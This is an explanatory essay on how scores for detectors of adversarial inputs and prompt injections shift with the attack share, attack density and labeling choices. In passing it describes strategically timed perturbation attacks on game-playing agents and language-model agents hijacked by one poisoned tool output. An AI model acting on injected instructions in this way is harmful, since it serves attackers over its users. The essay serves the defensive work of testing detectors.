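# Measuring detectors of adversarial inputs when only some inputs are attacked

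## What a detector test counts, and two meanings of "fraction attacked"

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered, or written from scratch, to make a machine-learning system misbehave. In early examples, the attacker added faint noise. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes perturbations too small for a person to notice that still change a model's output dramatically. The term now also covers text. An agent built on a language model reads emails, web pages and the results of the tools it uses, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of these, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Each item the protected system receives, such as a video frame, a prompt or a tool's output, is one observation. A detector is a separate program that labels observations, or groups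 of them, as attacked or clean.

Detectors often get better test results when more of the data is attacked. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports this for a shopping recommender. *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade* (2022) reports a similar result for an anomaly detector, which looks for records that depart from the normal pattern. On NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network traffic, that detector's average precision (a summary score between 0 and 1) rose from 0.650 with 2% anomalies in the test set to 0.750 with 10%.

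Such a rise may happen because busier attackers leave more evidence, so the detector catches more of what they do. Or the detector may work exactly as before, on a test that has become easier to score well on. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, deliberately produced the second situation by holding the training data fixed and putting more and more anomalies into the test set. Average precision and F1, another common summary score, rose steadily. A reader cannot tell which explanation is right from the rising scores alone, without knowing what the test counted.

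### Scores, thresholds and the four counts

Most detectors compute a number, the score, and flag an input when the score reaches a set threshold. For example, the detector that Lin and colleagues built for game-playing agents predicts the current video frame from the previous frames and the agent's recent actions. It then feeds both the predicted frame and the actual frame to the agent's policy, the network that assigns a probability to each possible action. The score is the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is small for a clean frame and tends to be large for an altered one, because an attacker alters a frame to change the agent's action.

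A lower threshold catches more attacks but sets off more false alarms, and it can be chosen to meet a target for either one. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on a prompt injection detector, sets the threshold so that at most 1% of 100 harmless queries trigger an alarm. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) instead sets it to flag 80% of the attacked examples in the training data.

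These two studies also label different things. *PVDetector* labels single queries, while Abbasi and colleagues give one score to the finished record of a whole agent session. The detection unit is whatever receives one label and is therefore counted once. It can be a single observation, a window of consecutive observations, or an entire episode or session.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 units, of which an attacker has altered 100. Detector A, an invented example, flags 90 of the attacked units and 45 of the 900 clean ones. Every unit then falls into one of four cells:

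| | Attacked | Not attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means attacked. This convention is not universal. Fourure and colleagues found anomaly detection papers that treat the normal class as positive, which changes the precision, recall and F1 they report.

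Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the fraction of attacked units that the detector flags, here 90/100 = 0.90. Some papers instead report the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall, here 0.10. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of unattacked units that the detector flags, here 45/900 = 0.05. Recall and the FPR each use a single column of the table.

Precision is the fraction of flagged units that are attacked, which is 90/135 = 0.67 from the top row of the table. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, but detector A flags only 5% of clean units and a third of its alarms are still false, because there are nine times as many clean units as attacked ones.

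Accuracy is the fraction of all units that the detector labels correctly, which here is (90 + 855)/1,000 = 0.945. A program that never flagged anything would score 0.900 on the same test, only 0.045 lower.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For detector A, this gives 180/235 = 0.77. The formula leaves out true negatives, the clean units that the detector correctly did not flag.

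Two more invented detectors make useful company for A. Detector B is cautious, with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.005. Detector C is trigger-happy, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20. On the same 1,000 units they would score, on average, as follows:

| Detector | True positives | False positives | Recall | FPR | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.945 | 0.77 |
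| B | 60 | 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.93 | 0.956 | 0.73 |
| C | 95 | 180 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.815 | 0.51 |

B wins on precision and accuracy, A on F1 and C on recall, so which detector is best depends on the score used. Some real detectors have a profile like B's. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-tests prompt-injection detectors for language-model agents, found four that kept false positives near zero on both of its agent benchmarks while catching more than half of the injections on each. Two of the four caught more than 70%.

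The three pairs of rates could also belong to a single detector at three thresholds, with B the strictest and C the loosest. Two common scores summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked unit scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Average precision is the precision averaged over the levels of recall that the detector reaches as the threshold falls. Neither score shows how a detector will behave at the one threshold an operator uses.

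### Why attackers attack only some of the time

A test designer can have an attacker alter every observation in a stream. Real attackers have reasons to alter only some observations, and an attack that does so is called intermittent.

One reason to attack only some observations is that each altered one takes work to produce, sometimes more than the attacker has time for. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that use an image generator to make false frames for game-playing agents, and one of the two generators it compares was too slow to attack in real time. Another reason is that every altered observation gives a detector one more chance to flag the attack. A third is that most moments hardly matter. In the video game Pong, a wrong move has no effect while the ball is on the far side of the screen but loses the point as the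 ball reaches the paddle.

The strategically-timed attack turned that last observation into a method. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, started from an earlier attack that altered every frame, and asked how few frames would do the same damage. An episode of L frames offers 2^L possible schedules of attack, far too many to search, so they used a rule of thumb. At each frame they took the probability the agent gave to its favourite action and subtracted the probability it gave to its least favourite:

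c = p(most preferred action) − p(least preferred action)

A value near zero means that the agent has no strong preference and that an attack would be wasted. A large value marks a moment when the choice matters. The attacker strikes only when c reaches a chosen cut-off, and then alters the frame so as to push the agent towards its least favourite action. A higher cut-off means fewer attacks. (Some of the agents estimated the value of each action instead of a probability, and for those the researchers converted the values into probabilities first.)

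Across five Atari games and two types of agent, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the agents' reward, on average, as much as attacking every step. This is solid evidence that timing matters. The researchers also argued that altering fewer frames would make an attack harder to detect, which is plausible, but the evidence for this is weaker because their experiments measured lost reward and involved no detector.

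Later work treats attack frequency as an ordinary experimental setting. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, varies it separately from the strength of each attack. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, the attacker attacks every 50 or every 100 steps. More frequent attacks did more harm both in that test and in the 2025 study with generated frames, although in the latter even infrequent attacks cut the agents' reward significantly. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off in choosing how often to attack, and a detector's input may contain anything from one altered observation in a hundred to an unbroken run of them.

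A single altered observation can be enough to redirect a language-model agent. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) built a collection of 12,536 agent sessions for training and testing detectors. Each attacked session contains exactly one poisoned tool output, and in more than half of them, every later step serves the attacker. Because the sessions are synthetic and were designed to have a single injection, they illustrate what one poisoned output can do but don't show how often real attackers stop at one.

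### Attack share and attack density

When attacks are intermittent, "the fraction attacked" is ambiguous. For example, in 100 agent sessions of 50 observations each, an attacker might target 10 sessions and alter 3 observations in each of them.

The attack share, π, is the fraction of detection units that are attacked. If the detector labels whole sessions, π is 10/100, or 10%. It is also called the base rate, prevalence or, in work on anomalies, the contamination rate. The attack density, f, is the fraction of observations altered inside one attacked session, which is 3/50, or 6%. Overall, the attacker has altered 30 of the 5,000 observations, or 0.6%. If the detector labels single observations, this overall fraction is the attack share. When sessions have equal length, it equals the fraction of sessions attacked times the attack density, 10% × 6%.

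Real data sets have the same spread. In AgentDrift, 5,536 of the 12,536 sessions (44%) are attacked. Each attacked session has one poisoned output and an average of 5.93 steps, a density of about 17%. Of all 71,024 observations, 7,036 (9.9%) carry an injection, including 1,500 injections the agent resisted. "10% of observations are attacked" and "44% of the data is attacked" could therefore both be correct descriptions of this collection.

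Published work uses similar words for both quantities. The "test attack share" that Abbasi and colleagues tabulate is π. They audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors. In the test sets that included both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share to test its effect. The "attack fraction" in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) is a density, the long-run fraction of time steps within one stream at which an attacker replaces the true sensor signal with a false one.

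The two quantities affect a detector's scores in different ways, as the table for detector A shows. Adding more attacked sessions of the same kind raises π. The attacked column grows relative to the clean one, but the detector still catches nine in ten attacked sessions and flags one in twenty clean ones. Scores that combine the two columns, such as precision, accuracy and F1, can therefore change even though the detector treats each session as it did before.

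An attacker who alters more observations in each targeted session raises f without changing the size of the attacked column. Those sessions may well be easier to detect. If they are, some move from the "not flagged" cell to the "flagged" cell, and recall goes up. Rani and Franceschetti prove a version of this for their own detector, which averages a measure of inconsistency over a long stream. They show that the shift an attack produces in the average is proportional to the attack fraction.

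Results are hardest to interpret when one setting changes both quantities. Lin and colleagues tested their frame-prediction detector with an "attack ratio" of 0.5, which gave the attacker an even chance of attacking at each time step. The density within an episode was therefore about one half. But their detector labels frames one at a time, so the same setting also determines the attack share of the test (which may be below one half, because they counted as positives only the attacks that changed the agent's action). If they had raised the ratio to 0.9, a change in precision would have had at least two possible causes, because clean frames would have become scarce in the test and the detector would more often have made its predictions from altered earlier frames.

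## How each score moves with the attack share when the detector stays the same

Suppose a tester builds several test sets by mixing sessions from a large attacked pool and a large clean pool in different proportions. The detector, its threshold and the kinds of session in each pool stay the same. This is a pure share shift, in which the attack share π changes but the detector's scores keep the same distribution for attacked sessions and the same distribution for clean ones. Apart from sampling noise, recall (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR) stay the same, and any change in the other performance measures comes from the change in π.

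The two rates and the attack share are enough to fill in the table of four cells, now written as fractions of the whole test set:

| | Attacked | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | π·TPR | (1 − π)·FPR |
| Not flagged | π·(1 − TPR) | (1 − π)·(1 − FPR) |

These three quantities determine the whole table (Williams, *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, 2021), so they also determine every score calculated from it.

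### Accuracy

Adding the cells for flagged attacked units and unflagged clean ones gives

accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR)

Accuracy is the average of the detector's success rate on attacked units (TPR) and its success rate on clean units (1 − FPR), weighted by the attack share π and the clean share 1 − π. It changes linearly with π, with slope TPR − (1 − FPR), so it rises with the attack share only if the detector is better on attacked units than on clean ones.

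A detector's accuracy can change with the attack share even when its ability to tell attacks from clean units stays the same. Detector A labels 90% of attacked units and 95% of clean ones correctly, so its accuracy falls slightly, from 0.950 to 0.925, as the attack share rises from 1% to 50%. Detector C labels 95% of attacked units correctly but only 80% of clean ones, so its accuracy rises over the same range, from 0.802 to 0.875. Detector B rarely flags clean units but misses 40% of attacks, and its accuracy drops from 0.991 to 0.798.

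Scores also move in both directions on real data. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) describes four models that separate attacks from benign network traffic, using a data set built around 105 internet-connected devices. The models and their thresholds stayed the same across two test sets. One kept the mix of the cleaned data, with attacks making up 94.7% of 3.1 million records. The other had the same 163,513 benign records and an equal number of attacks.

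Logistic regression, the simplest of the four models, catches 83% of attacks but correctly labels only 69% of benign records. Its accuracy was 0.761 on the balanced set and 0.822 on the attack-heavy one. The three models built from decision trees are slightly better on benign traffic than on attacks, and their accuracy was lower on the attack-heavy set. XGBoost's, for example, fell from 0.984 to 0.973. The formula predicts the changes for logistic regression and XGBoost to within 0.001.

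### Precision

The top row of the four-cell table gives precision:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

As attacks make up a larger share of the inputs, true alarms increase and false alarms decrease, so precision rises for any detector that catches some attacks and raises some false alarms. Precision runs from 0 when there are no attacks to 1 when every input is an attack.

The same formula is easier to use in odds, meaning the number of attacked units for each clean one:

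odds after an alarm = odds before the alarm × TPR/FPR

Detector A's TPR/FPR ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. With 10% attacks, the odds that an input is an attack are 1:9. An alarm multiplies those odds by 18, giving 18:9, so there are two true alarms for each false one and precision is 0.667. With 1% attacks, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, and precision is 0.154. The ratio is 120 for detector B and 4.75 for detector C.

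When attacks are rare, making them ten times rarer cuts the odds that a flagged input is an attack by a factor of about ten, and a detector needs an FPR about ten times lower to make up for it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of benign interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. When 0.1% are attacks, the defence has to cut wrong interventions to 0.1% of benign interactions to reach 47.4%. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase the odds by only a ninth.

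The precision curve is steep at low attack shares and flat at high ones. Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, works out where it bends most sharply:

π = √FPR / (√TPR + √FPR)

For detector A this is about 19%, where precision is 0.81. Above that share, each extra percentage point of attacks adds less than one percentage point of precision. Below it, each adds more than one, and close to zero each adds about 18. Precision is therefore much more sensitive to the attack share for an operator who faces 1% attacks than in a test with 50%.

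A detector can have a high F1 on a test set and still have low precision when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa to flag prompt injections, and it reached an F1 of 0.988 on their ordinary test set. They calculated that, at the same threshold, its precision would be 0.893 with 10% attacks, 0.431 with 1% and 0.070 with 0.1%. All three figures follow from a single TPR/FPR ratio of about 75, so they add no evidence about the detector. They also depend on clean prompts in use resembling those in the test, but the same detector raised false alarms on about a third of harmless prompts about security topics, taken from public collections.

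### F1

Putting recall and the formula for precision into the harmonic mean gives

F1 = 2π·TPR / (π·(1 + TPR) + (1 − π)·FPR)

When only the attack share π changes, recall stays constant and precision rises with π, so F1 rises too. As π nears 100%, F1 approaches 2·TPR/(1 + TPR), which is 0.947 for detector A. Fourure and colleagues produced a steady rise in F1 by adding anomalies to a test set, which fits this pattern.

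Here is detector A at four attack shares:

| Attack share π | Recall | FPR | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.667 | 0.766 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.154 | 0.263 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.018 | 0.035 |

The detector's recall and FPR are the same in every row, but F1 rises from 0.035 to 0.923 and accuracy falls as you read up the table from rare attacks to common ones. Someone who saw only the F1 column might wrongly conclude that the detector works far better against frequent attacks.

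### What a useless detector would score

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what a detector with no skill would get on the same test, and that also depends on π. A detector that never raises an alarm is right only about the clean units, so its accuracy is 1 − π. A detector that always raises an alarm has TPR = FPR = 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). A detector that assigns scores at random has an average precision close to π, because at any threshold the flagged units are a random sample of the test set.

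| Attack share π | Accuracy, never alarming | F1, always alarming | Average precision, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.182 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With 1% attacks, detector A has an accuracy of 0.950, which is worse than the 0.990 of a program that never raises an alarm. A detector is more accurate than that program only when more than half of its alarms are true. For A, that requires an attack share above 5.3%. A can still be useful at 1%, because it catches 90% of attacks. Accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators would do.

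When a test set is mostly attacks, a program that flags every input is hard to beat on accuracy and F1. On the attack-heavy traffic in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, flagging everything would give an accuracy of 0.947 and an F1 of 0.973. Logistic regression scored lower, at 0.822 and 0.898. The researchers also chose its threshold to maximize F1 on validation data with the same mix. This raised its test F1 to 0.939, but the model then flagged 69% of benign records, which the researchers rejected as operationally unacceptable.

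In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran several prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 examples, of which 88.2% were attacks. The smaller version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a ready-made classifier, had an average precision of 0.908, only slightly above the 0.882 that random scores would get. At its default threshold it caught 9.2% of attacks and flagged 14.3% of harmless inputs, so a flagged input was less likely to be an attack than one picked at random. Its precision still works out at about 0.83, because most of the examples were attacks. Lan and colleagues attribute the high average precision partly to the share of attacks, and warn against reading the pooled results as a general ranking.

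### Why AUROC stays still and average precision moves

AUROC compares the scores of one randomly drawn attacked unit and one randomly drawn clean unit, so its expected value does not depend on the attack share. A test with few attacks does give a noisier estimate.

Average precision does depend on class sizes, because precision does. Suppose that B, A and C are a single detector at three thresholds, and that a fourth threshold is so low that it flags everything. Average precision takes the precision at each threshold and weights it by the recall gained there. With 1% attacks this gives

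0.60 × 0.548 + 0.30 × 0.154 + 0.05 × 0.046 + 0.05 × 0.010 = 0.378

Repeating the sum for the other attack shares gives:

| Attack share π | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| 10% | 0.954 | 0.780 |
| 1% | 0.954 | 0.378 |
| 0.1% | 0.954 | 0.070 |

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two scores into matching formulas. (AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates.) Let t be the score of a randomly chosen attacked unit, and let E stand for the average over all such choices:

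AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π)·E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

FPR(t) is the fraction of clean units that score above t, and P(score > t) is the fraction of all units that do. π does not appear in the AUROC formula. It enters the other formula through the factor 1 − π and through P(score > t), which combines attacked and clean units in proportion to their numbers.

Experimental results match the algebra. Williams trained a classifier on artificial data and tested it once with equal classes and once with ten negatives for each positive. Applying the formula for precision to the equal-class results closely predicted the whole precision-recall curve for the unequal classes. In the network-traffic study, logistic regression's AUROC was 0.817 on both test sets, but its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.841 when attacks made up 50% of the test set to 0.987 when they made up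 94.7%.

Researchers disagree about which of the two scores to prefer when attacks are rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image-analysis software, includes a simulation with a rare positive class in which the AUROC is 0.95 but the average precision is only 0.32. The lower number better reflects how many alarms will be false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) also recommends precision and recall for rare attacks, but adds that both can mislead if the test set contains unrealistically many attacks.

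McDermott and colleagues reject the common claim that average precision is generally the better score for comparing models on unbalanced data. They consider a mistake in which a clean unit ranks just above an attacked one. Correcting it raises AUROC by the same amount wherever it occurs, but raises average precision more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. In their view, the choice of score should therefore depend on which mistakes are harmful, not on rarity alone. Their argument concerns models tested on the same data, so it doesn't affect the practical warning from *Metrics reloaded* that average precisions from tests with different attack shares can't be compared directly.

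### Axelsson's calculation and the base-rate fallacy

Computer security researchers have known since the 1990s that precision falls when attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) asked how low an intrusion detector's FPR must be for its alarms to be worth reading.

To introduce the problem, the paper describes a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure. Ignoring how rare a condition is when judging a positive result is called the base-rate fallacy.

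Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day, its computers write 1,000,000 audit records, which are log entries about what users and programs do. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. The attack share is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. The odds that a record is attacked start at roughly 1 to 50,000, and an alarm multiplies them by 100,000, giving 2 to 1. Lowering recall to a more realistic 0.7 reduces precision only to 58%, whereas raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2% even with perfect recall. If every ten records count as one event, the site then gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the ability to recognize attacks,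 limits how useful such a detector can be.

Most of the numbers in the calculation are assumptions. Axelsson had no measurements of how often attackers target such a site and called one or two attempts a day "not unreasonable". The ten records per intrusion came from an earlier study of traces that attacks leave in the logs of one operating system. The calculation also assumes a single kind of intrusion and a single security officer, who has other duties and will start ignoring alarms if too many are false. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), puts that limit at about half of all alarms. Axelsson drew on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants because computer security lacked such experiments.

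Precision depends heavily on the assumed number of intrusions. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, the same detector with perfect recall would have a precision of 95%, and with one intrusion every five days it would have 17%. But whatever the attack share is, the FPR can't be much higher than that share if half of all alarms are to be true.

In the journal version, Axelsson compared the target FPR of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times the target, though a few came close to it.

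### What later reviews found

Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reported that most intrusion detectors based on machine learning still had FPRs around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. The review estimates the workload for a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handles 12 alarms an hour, about 37,000 analysts would have to be on duty at once. The estimate shows that an error rate well under 1% can be unworkable, although a system that groups packets before raising an alarm would need far fewer analysts.

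Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Of the twelve papers the review lists, five define it as the FPR, one as false positives divided by all alarms (one minus precision), and three by the formula for the false-negative rate. When only the attack share changes, the FPR stays constant while one minus precision can go from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so readers have to check the definition before using the number.

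How often researchers commit the fallacy itself is less clear. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged the fallacy fully present in 10% of them. They found unsuitable performance measures, at least to some degree, in more than half. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security research. The reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt, which may explain part of the gap between 10% and 77%. The survey also reached authors from only 13 of the 30 papers.

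A more basic problem is that many papers leave out the numbers needed for the formulas. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that a recall of 99% doesn't answer an operator's question unless the paper also gives the false-alarm rate at the base rate in use. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, tried to recover both rates from 21 articles on intrusion detection. They could do so for only five, and one of those gave a range for recall instead of a single value. (They could not obtain the full text of six others, so some of the missing rates may exist.)

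Measurements from working security teams are even scarcer. Yang, Chen and colleagues note in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that earlier work on excessive alerts relied on user studies, so they collected alerts from a real security operations centre. One of the user studies, *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, surveyed 20 security practitioners, who confirmed that their tools raise many false alarms. In a further study with 21 practitioners, most of the supposed false positives turned out to be "benign triggers", where the tool had correctly detected the activity it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation. These alarms count as false if "positive" means an actual attack, but not if it means suspicious activity, and the choice of definition changes both the FPR and the attack share.

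## Choosing what counts as one attack and one alarm

Precision, accuracy and F1 depend on the attack share π, which is partly determined by the detection unit the evaluator chooses. Suppose an attacker alters 10,000 of the 1,000,000 observations in a stream. If the detector labels single observations, π is 1%. If it labels windows of 100 consecutive observations, π depends on how the attacker spaces the alterations.

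Suppose the data is split into 10,000 windows of 100 observations each. If an attacker alters each observation with an independent probability of 1%, a window is left untouched with probability 0.99^100 = 0.366, so π, the fraction of windows that contain an attack, is about 63%. If the attacker instead makes the same 10,000 alterations in 100 bursts of 100, each burst touches one window if it lines up with the window's boundaries and two if it doesn't, so π is between 1% and 2%.

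If detector A labelled these windows with its usual rates, its precision would be 0.97 against the scattered attacks and between 0.15 and 0.27 against the bursts. In practice, its recall would probably also differ between the two cases, because an attacked window contains an average of 1.6 altered observations in the scattered case and 50 to 100 in the burst case. Window length also changes π, which against the scattered attacks is about 10% for windows of 10 observations and almost 100% for windows of 1,000.

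### Matching the unit to the use

The best unit is usually whatever the operator will act on. An operator who wants to block or replace single inputs needs a label for each observation as it arrives, so the unit is one observation, even if the detector also uses earlier ones. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence of this kind for simulated robots. Its detector uses the whole sequence so far but labels only the latest observation, and a second network replaces that observation if the detector flags it.

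That history can matter a great deal. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) compares detectors for multi-turn attacks on language-model agents. A detector that used a single step had precision 1.00 but recall of only 0.15, for an F1 of 0.26. One that used three consecutive turns scored higher, and the best detector used features of the whole interaction.

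An operator who wants to stop an episode needs only one alarm, provided it comes early enough, so the natural unit is the episode, with the time of its first alarm recorded. A false alarm stops a whole episode, so the FPR should be the fraction of clean episodes that the detector stops. This can be far higher than the FPR for single observations. If one flag is enough to stop an episode, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean observations, independently of one another, will stop 9.5% of clean episodes that last 100 observations.

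For an audit after the fact, the unit can be the finished session. The detector can then use everything in the record, including the consequences of an attack, so a good result doesn't show that it could have blocked the attack.

The unit must also have the form in which it reaches the protected system. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) first scored injected instructions on their own, then discarded the results because an indirect injection arrives inside a document. For instructions that hijack a model's task in harmless-sounding words, one detector, ProtectAI-v2, assigned an average attack probability of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 when they were inside a document.

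### Whether a failed attack counts

An attacker may alter a frame without changing what the agent does, or plant an instruction that the model does not follow. An evaluator can count such a failed attempt as an attack, count it as clean, or leave it out.

Lin and colleagues counted an attack as a positive only if it changed the agent's action, because including failed attempts "may produce unreasonably high performance". They tested their frame-prediction detector on five Atari games at an attack ratio of 0.5, using three methods of generating altered frames. Its precision-recall curves were generally better than those of three detectors built for single images.

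The paper doesn't explain how the inflation would arise. One possibility is that extra positives raise the attack share, which raises precision. Recall could fall, because a failed attack probably shifts the agent's action probabilities less and so gets a lower score.

An invented example shows both effects. An attacker alters 500 of 1,000 frames, and 300 of the alterations change the agent's action. A detector flags 270 of the 300 successful attacks, 100 of the 200 failed ones and 25 of the 500 clean frames.

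| Treatment of failed attacks | Attack share | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as attacks | 50% | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Leave out | 37.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Count as clean | 30% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The detector raises the same alarms in every row. Lin and colleagues don't report how many attacks succeeded, or whether they excluded failed attacks or counted them as clean, so a reader can't work out the attack share behind their curves. In another experiment they varied the attack ratio from 0 to 1, but they measured the agents' rewards, so their study gives no evidence on whether the detector does better when attacks are more frequent.

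Whether failed prompt injections count as attacks can reverse a ranking of detectors. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted five methods that read a language model's internal activity and ran each on 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs. On one of their two models, a version of Qwen, 800 injections succeeded, meaning that the response materially followed the attacker's instruction. PIShield, designed to recognize that an injection is present, had the highest AUROC of the five for failed injections (0.898) and the lowest for successful ones (0.637). Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, had the highest AUROC for successful injections (0.949) but only 0.691 for failed ones. AUROC therefore depends on which attacks count as positives, even though it doesn't depend on the share of inputs that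 are attacks.

Some detectors are less sensitive to this choice. Biswas ran about 210 injections against two small language models that had no other defence, and 41% worked on the first model and 43% on the second. ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of all injections, 64% of those that worked on the first model, and 68% of those that worked on the second, so counting only the successful injections would barely have changed its recall.

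Counting only successes can also make attacks look very rare. The public LLMail-Inject collection contains emails that participants in a challenge wrote to attack an email assistant. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) labels each email by how far it got, from being retrieved by the assistant to full success. In the first phase of the challenge 0.814% succeeded fully, and in the second 0.337%. Every submission is an attempt, so π for these emails is 100% if attempts count as attacks and below 1% if only full successes count.

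Whether an attack succeeds depends on the protected model, so labels based on success change when an operator replaces the model. An operator who blocks inputs will usually want to count every attempt, because one that fails today may work on the next model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections in web pages, treats every attacked page as a positive and measures attack success separately. Reporting recall for all attempts and for successful attacks would cover both definitions.

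A few inputs labeled as attacks in published collections are hard to call attacks. Biswas found that BIPIA, a standard set of indirect injections, includes planted instructions such as a request to recommend a book. A detector may be right to let those through, so Biswas removed them before measuring recall.

### Labels around the edges of an attack

Evaluators also mislabel units by accident. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the first labeling method marked a tool output as attacked only if it contained the injected text word for word. The test software had re-wrapped injections that ran over several lines, so this method labeled every output carrying one common attack as benign. Any detector that caught those attacks then appeared to raise false alarms. The researchers fixed this by running each tool call twice, once in a clean environment and once in an injected one, and comparing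 the outputs.

An observation can be clean and still show the effects of an earlier attack, as in the AgentDrift sessions where the agent keeps serving the attacker after one poisoned tool output. A detector that monitors the agent's behaviour may well flag those later steps. If the evaluator labels the steps clean, each flag counts as a false positive even though the agent is under the attacker's control. Labelling the steps as attacked makes sense when testing whether a detector finds hijacked behaviour, but leaving them out is fairer when testing whether it finds altered inputs.

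Earlier attacks can also disturb a detector that relies on history. Lin and colleagues tested this by periodically attacking 200 consecutive frames, so their detector had to predict frames from earlier ones that had been altered. Its score still tracked the attacked periods closely, but they showed this for only one run in each of three games.

An evaluation needs a rule for when a partly attacked window counts as attacked. Suppose a burst of 100 altered observations covers the last 30 observations of one window and the first 70 of the next. The burst produces two attacked windows if one altered observation is enough, but only one if at least half the window must be altered. The choice matters far more for the scattered attacks, where 63% of windows count as attacked under the first rule and almost none do under the second. The second rule is hard to defend when a single altered observation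 can cause the damage.

Many evaluators use windows that advance one observation at a time. A single altered observation then falls inside 100 windows of length 100, so one attack is counted as 100 positives. Neighboring windows are nearly identical, so a detector that catches one will probably catch most of the others. The test therefore contains much less evidence than its count of positives suggests.

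### Scoring attacks that last

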